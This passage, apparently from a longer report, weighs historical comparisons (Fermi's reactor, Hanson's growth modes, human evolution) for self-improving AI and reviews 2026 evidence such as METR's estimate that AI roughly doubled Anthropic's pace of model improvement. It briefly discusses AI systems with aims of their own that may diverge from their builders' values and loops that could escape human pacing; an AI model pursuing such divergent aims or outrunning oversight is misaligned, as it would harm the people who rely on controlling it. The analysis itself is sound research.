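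Organisations are not superior at everything either. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by voting. Kasparov won, even though they had expert advisers and a day for each move. Large groups are very good at work they can divide into parts, but a vote doesn't turn thousands of ordinary chess players into one genius. The superintelligence Good imagined would be better at both kinds of task.

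Companies also find it hard to copy or improve themselves. To open a second branch as good as the first, a company has to find and train a second staff, and much of what the first staff know is not written down. It can spend its profits on research and better managers, but those managers are still limited to human abilities.

Farrell and colleagues' warning against treating models as agents also has a limit. A model can be a summary of human writing and still act like an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work towards a goal step by step, and being built from that writing doesn't settle what it will do.

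### Using several comparisons together

Rehman thinks decision-makers will understand more by combining several imperfect comparisons than by searching for a single correct one. He borrows from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to resemble a mixture of the printing press, the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Rehman admits that each of these comparisons is flawed, because the press copied human writing, engines were mechanical, and the atomic bomb posed no problem like that of keeping a superintelligent agent's values compatible with those of the state that built it. But he uses history to find new questions rather than ready-made answers. He also adds animal minds and ancient myths, because history alone has so few examples of unfamiliar intelligence.

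This is good advice for somebody who is looking for questions. A minister who thinks only of the bomb may forget about schools, and one who thinks only of electricity may forget about sabotage. The table shows what each precedent would bring to such a mixture:

| Precedent | Superiority across many fields | Self-improvement | Aims of its own | Cheap copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | no | no | no | no |
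| Printing | no | no | no | yes, of texts |
| Steam engines | no, only power | partly: engines help to supply fuel and iron | no | no |
| Electricity | no | no | no | no |
| Machine tools | no, only precision | partly: workers test and correct | no | no |
| Computers in chip design | no, only calculation | partly: engineers direct the work | no | yes, of software |
| Companies and markets | partly: work that people can divide | partly: at the speed of people | doubtful: they can act against their founders' intentions | no |

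Acemoglu's mixture of press, engine and bomb has no aims of its own. Adding companies would supply the aims and adding chip design would supply a better feedback loop, so every column would have at least a partial entry. But the mixture would then be harder to use for prediction, because its parts have different implications. Electricity suggests decades of adjustment, while the bomb suggests that a few months' lead could be decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar problem in seeking a middle way between their view and *AI 2027*, because ideas from incompatible accounts of cause and effect may not form a consistent whole.

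Separate precedents also cannot show how the four features would work together. When Maudslay built a more accurate lathe, the lathes he had already sold stayed as they were, and their owners had to buy new ones. A self-improving AI that found a better way to do research could pass it to every copy of itself, and they could all then work on the next improvement.

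## Chain reactions, economic growth and evolution as models

The history of lathes and steam engines shows that improvements can lead to further improvements, but it gives no formula for how fast this happens. Physicists, however, have an exact rule for nuclear chain reactions, economists have fitted curves to the growth of the world economy, and biologists know roughly how long natural selection took to produce humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. If one of these patterns also held for self-improving AI, people could use it to forecast an intelligence explosion.

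### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The important number, r, is how many further splits each split causes on average. In AI research, r would be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress makes possible.

Suppose researchers make one unit of progress. It leads to r more units, those lead to r² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + r + r² + r³ + … Multiplying this series by r removes the first 1, so the total minus r times the total is 1. The total is therefore 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total has no limit.

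| Value of r | Gains in successive rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 … | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 … | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 … | no limit (over 1,100 after 50 rounds) |
| 1.1, falling by 0.1 each round | 1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.99 … | about 6 |
| 1.1, falling by 0.01 each round | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.29 … | about 36 |

Small differences in r change the total far more when r is near 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the total from 10 to 100.

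The formula assumes that r stays the same, which is unlikely in research, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. If r starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 each round, the total is only about 6, less than a steady 0.9 would give. If it falls by 0.01 each round, the gains grow for ten rounds, which looks like the start of an explosion, but then they shrink and the total levels off at about 36. To predict whether the gains will keep growing, one has to know both whether r is above 1 today and how quickly it is falling, which depends on the research itself.

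### What Fermi could measure

On 2 December 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. In his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that a very regular process can still cause an abrupt change. Fermi's team kept adding the same materials, but the pile behaved quite differently once r, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, passed 1.

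*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi raised r to 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000, and then he shut the pile down. He had said in advance that this time the level would keep climbing.

Fermi could say so because his team had measured r as the pile grew. While r is below 1, the number of neutrons in a pile with a steady neutron source settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − r). The team used its neutron counts to calculate when r would reach 1.

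The physicists also knew how long each round took. Most neutrons appear immediately, but a small fraction appear seconds or minutes later. With r so close to 1, the reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, so it grew slowly enough for a person to stop it. If r had been about 0.65 per cent above the threshold, the reaction would have grown without them, and the pile would have run out of control.

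In *Delayed Neutrons* (2026), Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney argues that self-improving AI can be governed for the same reason a reactor can be controlled. Delays slow it, in his view to a pace that human institutions can match, but he warns that these delays are shrinking. The comparison with a reactor is weakest here, because AI can help shorten a training run or take over a review that a person used to do, while nobody can change how long uranium's delayed neutrons take.

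Nobody can yet measure r for AI as Fermi did for uranium. Neutrons are easy to count, but progress in AI has no agreed unit. A system that goes from 98 to 99 per cent of answers correct has gained one percentage point but also halved its errors, and r depends on which measure is used. A chain reaction also only multiplies, like Goethe's brooms, because a neutron in the thousandth round is the same as one in the first. Each new AI model, however, may be better or worse than the last at finding the next improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly concludes that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

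Measurement doesn't remove every surprise either. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo was three times as powerful as its designers expected. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would play no part in the reaction.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for a pattern in the whole of economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three periods, which he called growth modes, described them reasonably well. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady rate, and each mode is far faster than the one before. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives these doubling times:

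| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years, approaching 6 | 60 times as fast, approaching 150 |

The figure for hunting is based on rough estimates that the population grew from about ten thousand people two million years ago to about four million when farming began, which is nearly nine doublings.

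Hanson then asked what would happen if the pattern continued. He wrote in his 1998 abstract that the data "weakly" suggest that a new mode, with a doubling time of days, might appear within a century. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts an economy that doubles every month or faster, after a change that takes less than five years.

Hanson's own numbers give forecasts that differ by a factor of about ten, because there are so few cases. If the next growth mode is 60 times as fast as an economy that doubles every 15 years, output will double every three months. If it is 250 times as fast as one that doubles every 6 years, output will double every nine days.

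*Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0, starting with about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. This looks more like continuous acceleration than separate modes, and if so, there is no particular reason to expect a jump. But doubling times stopped shrinking in the late twentieth century, and AI Impacts found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth over the last half-century had fallen far behind the long-term trend.

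A curve that fits past data well can still predict the future badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to historical world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was about 8.3 billion. A growth modeller who commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* thought the historical data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to an ordinary argument in words.

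Hanson's pattern is a reason not to dismiss very fast growth as impossible, since growth rates have jumped before. But it describes the whole economy and would fit a future without superintelligence.

### From apes to people

Vinge used the rise of humankind as a guide to superintelligence because he had no better one, and Yudkowsky has based much more of his argument on it. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and the two lines separated only six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yet people have been to the moon, and chimpanzees depend on people for their survival. Human intelligence is also very general, since people can design cars even though their ancestors never needed to. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects, so an AI might go from below human level to far above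 it without much warning.

The case does prove that a mind can gain that much from changes that look modest. It doesn't establish how much ability a given increase in brain size adds, because elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. Yudkowsky recognised this in *New report*, his announcement of a 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that larger brains were becoming more advantageous, presumably because their wiring improved. He did not treat that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence depends on brain size.

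The enormous effects also took a long time to appear. By Hanson's figures, our ancestors already had some of the largest brains on Earth two million years ago, but their population doubled only every 225,000 years. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Hanson attributes human success largely to the knowledge people accumulated once they had language, and thinks a cleverer group starting from nothing would lose to us. But an AI model learns from human writing in pretraining, so it would not start from nothing, and the long delay may not recur.

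Natural selection is also a poor guide to the speed of engineering, because it had no designer to plan ahead, and no budget or deadline. Nearly every evolutionary step had to be useful, or at least harmless, to the animal that had it. Engineers can tolerate a bad prototype and copy a good idea from another project, which suggests that they will be faster. But natural selection acted on variations in vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, while a company has to pay for every experiment and needs results before its money runs out. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so the six million years can't be converted into a forecast for AI.

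The human brain produced science, but science has so far left the brain much as it was. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects AI to move faster than evolution did. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the wheelbarrow's speed instead depended on how far it had already gone, the same push would produce exponential growth. This is a good reason to expect a different growth curve, but the prediction then rests on his account of feedback rather than on the evolutionary history of apes.

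Evolution is a better comparison than chain reactions or economic growth in one respect: it produced minds with aims of their own. It favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. So a process that selects minds by their results need not produce minds that want those results. Developers choose their training methods and can test the resulting systems, so experiments on AI should determine how far the same problem affects it.

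### A debate about which comparisons count

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with later material. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local explosion of ability. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so fast, perhaps within weeks or hours, that the project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but with the gains spreading through the economy.

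Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had any chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart was right about the future of computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users, which no small team can supply alone.

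Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. The people who used Engelbart's tools had the same brains as before, so very little of what they achieved with the tools improved their ability to invent. In his view, the only event of comparable size was the beginning of life, and even that was too different to extrapolate from, so he wanted to reason from causes instead.

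In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", posted on 19 November 2008, Hanson denied that people must choose between analogies and causes. He argued that any way of thinking about a thing keeps some details and leaves out others, depending on the purpose. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length and the weight of its head, but someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall needs its colour and texture, and can fairly compare it to a mask. Hanson wanted to think about machine minds using the ideas economists had developed to explain innovation and growth.

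Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?", asking how Hanson knew which details to keep. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method still works for a creature that nobody has poisoned before. Anyone who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI together has already assumed that they work alike, and Yudkowsky thought this assumption was most of Hanson's argument.

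This is close to Bartha's demand that an analogy come with a stated link, and Yudkowsky was right to insist on it. But Hanson also had a good point about causal stories. Someone who invents a new theory of intelligence and checks it only against past events can nearly always make it fit, whereas economists have at least tried their ideas on many cases.

The argument continued for years, and Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. In reference class tennis, each side answers the other's class with a different one, since there is no limit to the classes a person can choose. Some people, he said, declare "I'm taking my reference class and going home." He accused Hanson of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy.

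Hanson denied this in *Foom Debate, Again*, saying he was offering a "useful if weak" starting point, not a hidden law. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. So another new factor, such as AI that can redesign itself, probably won't have that effect unless there is some special reason to expect it. Hanson also thought that better ways of sharing innovations had mainly caused the three events, and that each had spread its gains more equally than the last.

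This is a reasonable starting point, and it avoids reference class tennis because new evidence can change it. Yudkowsky had offered a special reason, that greater ability helps produce still more ability, and he and Hanson disagreed about how strong that feedback would be. More historical cases could not have settled that disagreement. Hanson wrote that economic ideas should dominate "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

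### How their predictions turned out

In 2023 a blogger reviewed the predictions from the debate that could already be checked, and judged that Hanson had done slightly better. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand as millions of separate facts, would achieve little, and that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread easily between projects. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's, but the advances after 2012 depended on enormous numbers of chips.

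The blogger left some questions open, including how much AI would need from human culture. In 2017 a Go program became superhuman without studying any human games, which supported Yudkowsky's view. But the most general systems of 2023 had learned from a large share of everything people had written, which supported Hanson's.

Since then, the evidence on human culture has shifted somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that models trained on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and coding, learn from their own attempts. These models still start from human writing, however. Hanson's position on computing power looks stronger than before, because the leading companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

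Neither a basement project nor the wider economy has started growing explosively. But AI now writes most of its developers' code, so some of the AI self-growth that Hanson was waiting for has begun. By his own standard, evidence about AI should now count for more relative to the evidence from farming and industry.

### Thorstad's objections and the models that answer them

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth in AI could last long enough to matter. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so an explosion within months would require growth that keeps accelerating through many rounds of improvement.

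Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that changing the researchers would not help, because the easy ideas would still be gone.

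In a group of growth models published in 2025 and 2026, many of them by the research group Forethought, ideas get harder to find, but the number of researchers also changes. A better chip or program doesn't create more human researchers, but when AI does the research, halving the computing it needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome then depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

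Economists measure this with the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the return is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. (Many papers call this number r as well, but it differs from r in a chain reaction, where a value of 1 means no growth in the gains at all.)

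Thorstad's example of chips is less discouraging by this measure. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so the return was about 5 doublings per doubling of effort. Although ideas were getting much harder to find, progress would have accelerated if every improvement in chips had enlarged the research workforce by the same proportion.

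For AI software the estimates are lower but still above 1. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Ho and Whitfill that found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI took over all of the research, the return stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the feedback loop from better software about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration alone, the loop from better chip technology 65 per cent, and the loop from producing more chips 80 per cent. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration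 are also the slowest, because factories take years to build.

These models are an answer to the claim that diminishing returns must prevent an explosion, but a weaker answer to Thorstad's other main objection, that one bottleneck can hold up the whole process. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. A major training run can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to another assumption, that research can be split among any number of researchers. A million copies of an AI can't all usefully work on a problem whose next step depends on the last one.

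Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that several feedback loops can reinforce each other enough to overcome a bottleneck. In their simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other fields. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI learns to do the remaining tasks quickly enough. That condition is reasonable, but Thorstad mostly doubts that it will be met.

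Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This weakens the objection, but it also gives people who expect an explosion no reason to prefer the exponential scale.

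*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also accounts for the time each round takes, which mattered so much in Fermi's pile but is left out of most growth models. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, ability can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large each gain is. More likely, growth accelerates as machines replace people, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off. That could still be dangerous, because even if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, every year would bring a decade of progress.

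### What a borrowed law can show

Researchers can use a growth law from physics or economics to refute hasty arguments. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because r may be below 1 or may fall, and an explosion is still possible under diminishing returns if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Researchers can also use a growth law to identify which numbers they need, but the numbers have to come from AI research itself.

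Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a first attempt to estimate whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. They used an index of AI ability on which a model gains one point for roughly every 15 per cent improvement in the efficiency of its software, and assumed a return to research of about 1. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if one more point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of that gain was 9 per cent.

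These figures fit the chain reaction formula. A 15 per cent improvement leads to a further 9 per cent, so r is about 0.6, and the original gain eventually grows to about two and a half times its size. On this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development considerably, but without an explosion. However, the 9 per cent comes largely from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. They also found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI to do research, which is one of the most important inputs to the calculation.

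Better data would still leave some doubt. According to Forethought's 2026 analysis, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth may behave differently later. Measuring r would help, though, because it can start falling while the gains are still growing. In the example where r starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 each round, the gains grow for ten rounds, and somebody who recorded only the gains might well expect that growth to continue.

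## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the comparisons

Until recently, the public had to rely on AI companies' own claims about how much AI was speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, published a measurement after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

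That is evidence about self-improvement, the feature the older stories mostly lack. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 about the other three features doesn't all favour the same comparison.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

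The main measurement uses an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this index after October 2025 with how fast they had climbed it between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depends on the models and assumptions that go in:

| What METR compared | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
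| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The index covers tasks that a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR explained the lower figure of 1.4 by suggesting that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

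METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

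Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

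The missing analysis of bottlenecks is the more serious gap, because bottlenecks are one of the best remaining reasons to expect that an intelligence explosion won't happen. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it can't publish the details.

Still, the visit produced information the public would not otherwise have had. Mowshowitz explains that once Anthropic's unreleased models are on the graph, one can no longer argue, as one could from the released models alone, that the company made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version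 was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

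### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. AI speeds up only the methods, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
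2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Staff at Anthropic informally put it at about twelvefold. The agreement is only modest evidence, because each of Cotra's steps could easily change the answer by a factor of two, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial of early 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them by about 20 per cent.

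Kwa (2026), also of METR, based his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up, a standard economic formula puts their total output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times what it was. After allowing for padding and unneeded programs, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His figure covers only help with code up to the middle of the year, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's. But a range of 2.5 to 10 or more is far less precise than what Fermi had.

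### What Claude does, and what people still do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower.

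Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published these figures, along with a call for an industrywide pause, while preparing to go public. An AI company can gain from looking either fast or careful, so it is hard to say which way its interests would bias the numbers. Ordinary mistakes are easier to find. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic, it objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

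Anthropic's experiments are more informative than its line counts. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, its best model made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

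In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

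Anthropic also tested models' judgement by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing models the work up to that point, and asking them what to do next. A Claude model that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the increase is more informative than the scores themselves, and a score above half doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

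Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, provides a newer measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew up about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July records, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of work, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. By August Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

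Frankenstein's creature had the notes on his own making and never tried to use them. Claude uses Anthropic's records and code to help build its successors, so the creature is already an outdated comparison on this point. *R.U.R.* is closer to the present, because its human characters keep the most important step for themselves. At Anthropic that step is choosing what to work on, and the people there expect their share of it to shrink.

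### Naam's doubts about the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction novelist, accepts that AI helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now even to sustain itself. One reason he gives is that ideas get harder to find. Another is that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

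If Naam's measure of strength works like r in a chain reaction, its present value would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would eventually enlarge each improvement by a quarter at most. METR's central figures suggest stronger feedback. If AI raises Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, the formula 1/(1 − r) gives an r of about 0.4. This rough calculation assumes that the feedback has settled down. A loop with r above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace on its way up, so a single measurement can't tell the two apart. A second measurement a year later would help a great deal. Naam would look right if the pace was still about double, but not if it had risen to four or five times without a matching rise in compute.

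Naam published his essay on 27 September, almost six weeks before METR's assessment, and claimed in one heading that there are no signs of acceleration. That claim now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His main point still holds, because research can get much faster without accelerating out of control. Whether it does so also matters less than it may seem to. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remarks that AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion.

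### Whose self is improving

METR measured how fast a company, Anthropic, is improving its models. The loop it found runs through old models, new models, the decisions of a few thousand people, chips and a great deal of money. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and suggests that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. If the system is a single model, almost nothing improves itself, since a finished model does not usually change. Self-improvement is plainly happening if the system is the whole company, but companies have been improving themselves for centuries.

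It is useful to ask how much of the loop would still run without people. According to a technical paper Salvaggio quotes, every such loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Whitworth's flat plates also depended on a reliable test. Anthropic's speed experiment has an excellent signal, because a program either runs faster and passes its checks or it doesn't. The experiment on supervising a stronger model also had one, once people had written the scoring rule.

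Without such a signal, agents have done much worse. Salvaggio argues against the idea of self-improvement by citing an experiment in which researchers gave agents questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published. Those scientists then graded the agents' work. The agents could set up the engineering but did not respond to feedback. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the same sound circulates until it is only noise. The comparison fits a loop that has lost its outside signal, but it may make the problem look too permanent. Engineers can stop the noise by moving the microphone, and AI companies are working hard on better signals.

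The comparison with a growing child or creature fits the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 poorly. A firm whose machines do a rapidly increasing share of its research fits much better, as does the history of chip design. The firm's employees can still refuse to continue, but nobody has published an estimate of how much their refusal would slow the work.

### Famous proofs and freelance jobs

In 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra about when a map made of polynomials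 can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions.

There was a similar advance in computer science in October, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how hard certain basic problems are. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. One of the problems is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the new method lowers an exponent in its running time from 2 to 1.9992. That would save less than 2 per cent of the work for a list of a billion numbers, but other researchers had built many results on the assumption that the exponent could not be lowered.

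These results partly avoid the difficulty Vinge met as a novelist, because a real machine can produce an idea that no human has had, and people can check it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. When Khanna, Putterman and Song published a new algorithm in November for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, they credited AI with all the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. People can still understand an idea that a machine reached first. No story in this tradition has a scene like that, perhaps because an author would need a real theorem to write it.

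The same generation of models cannot do most freelance jobs as well as a professional. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents match or beat professionals on real projects that clients had paid those professionals to do. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects that month. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

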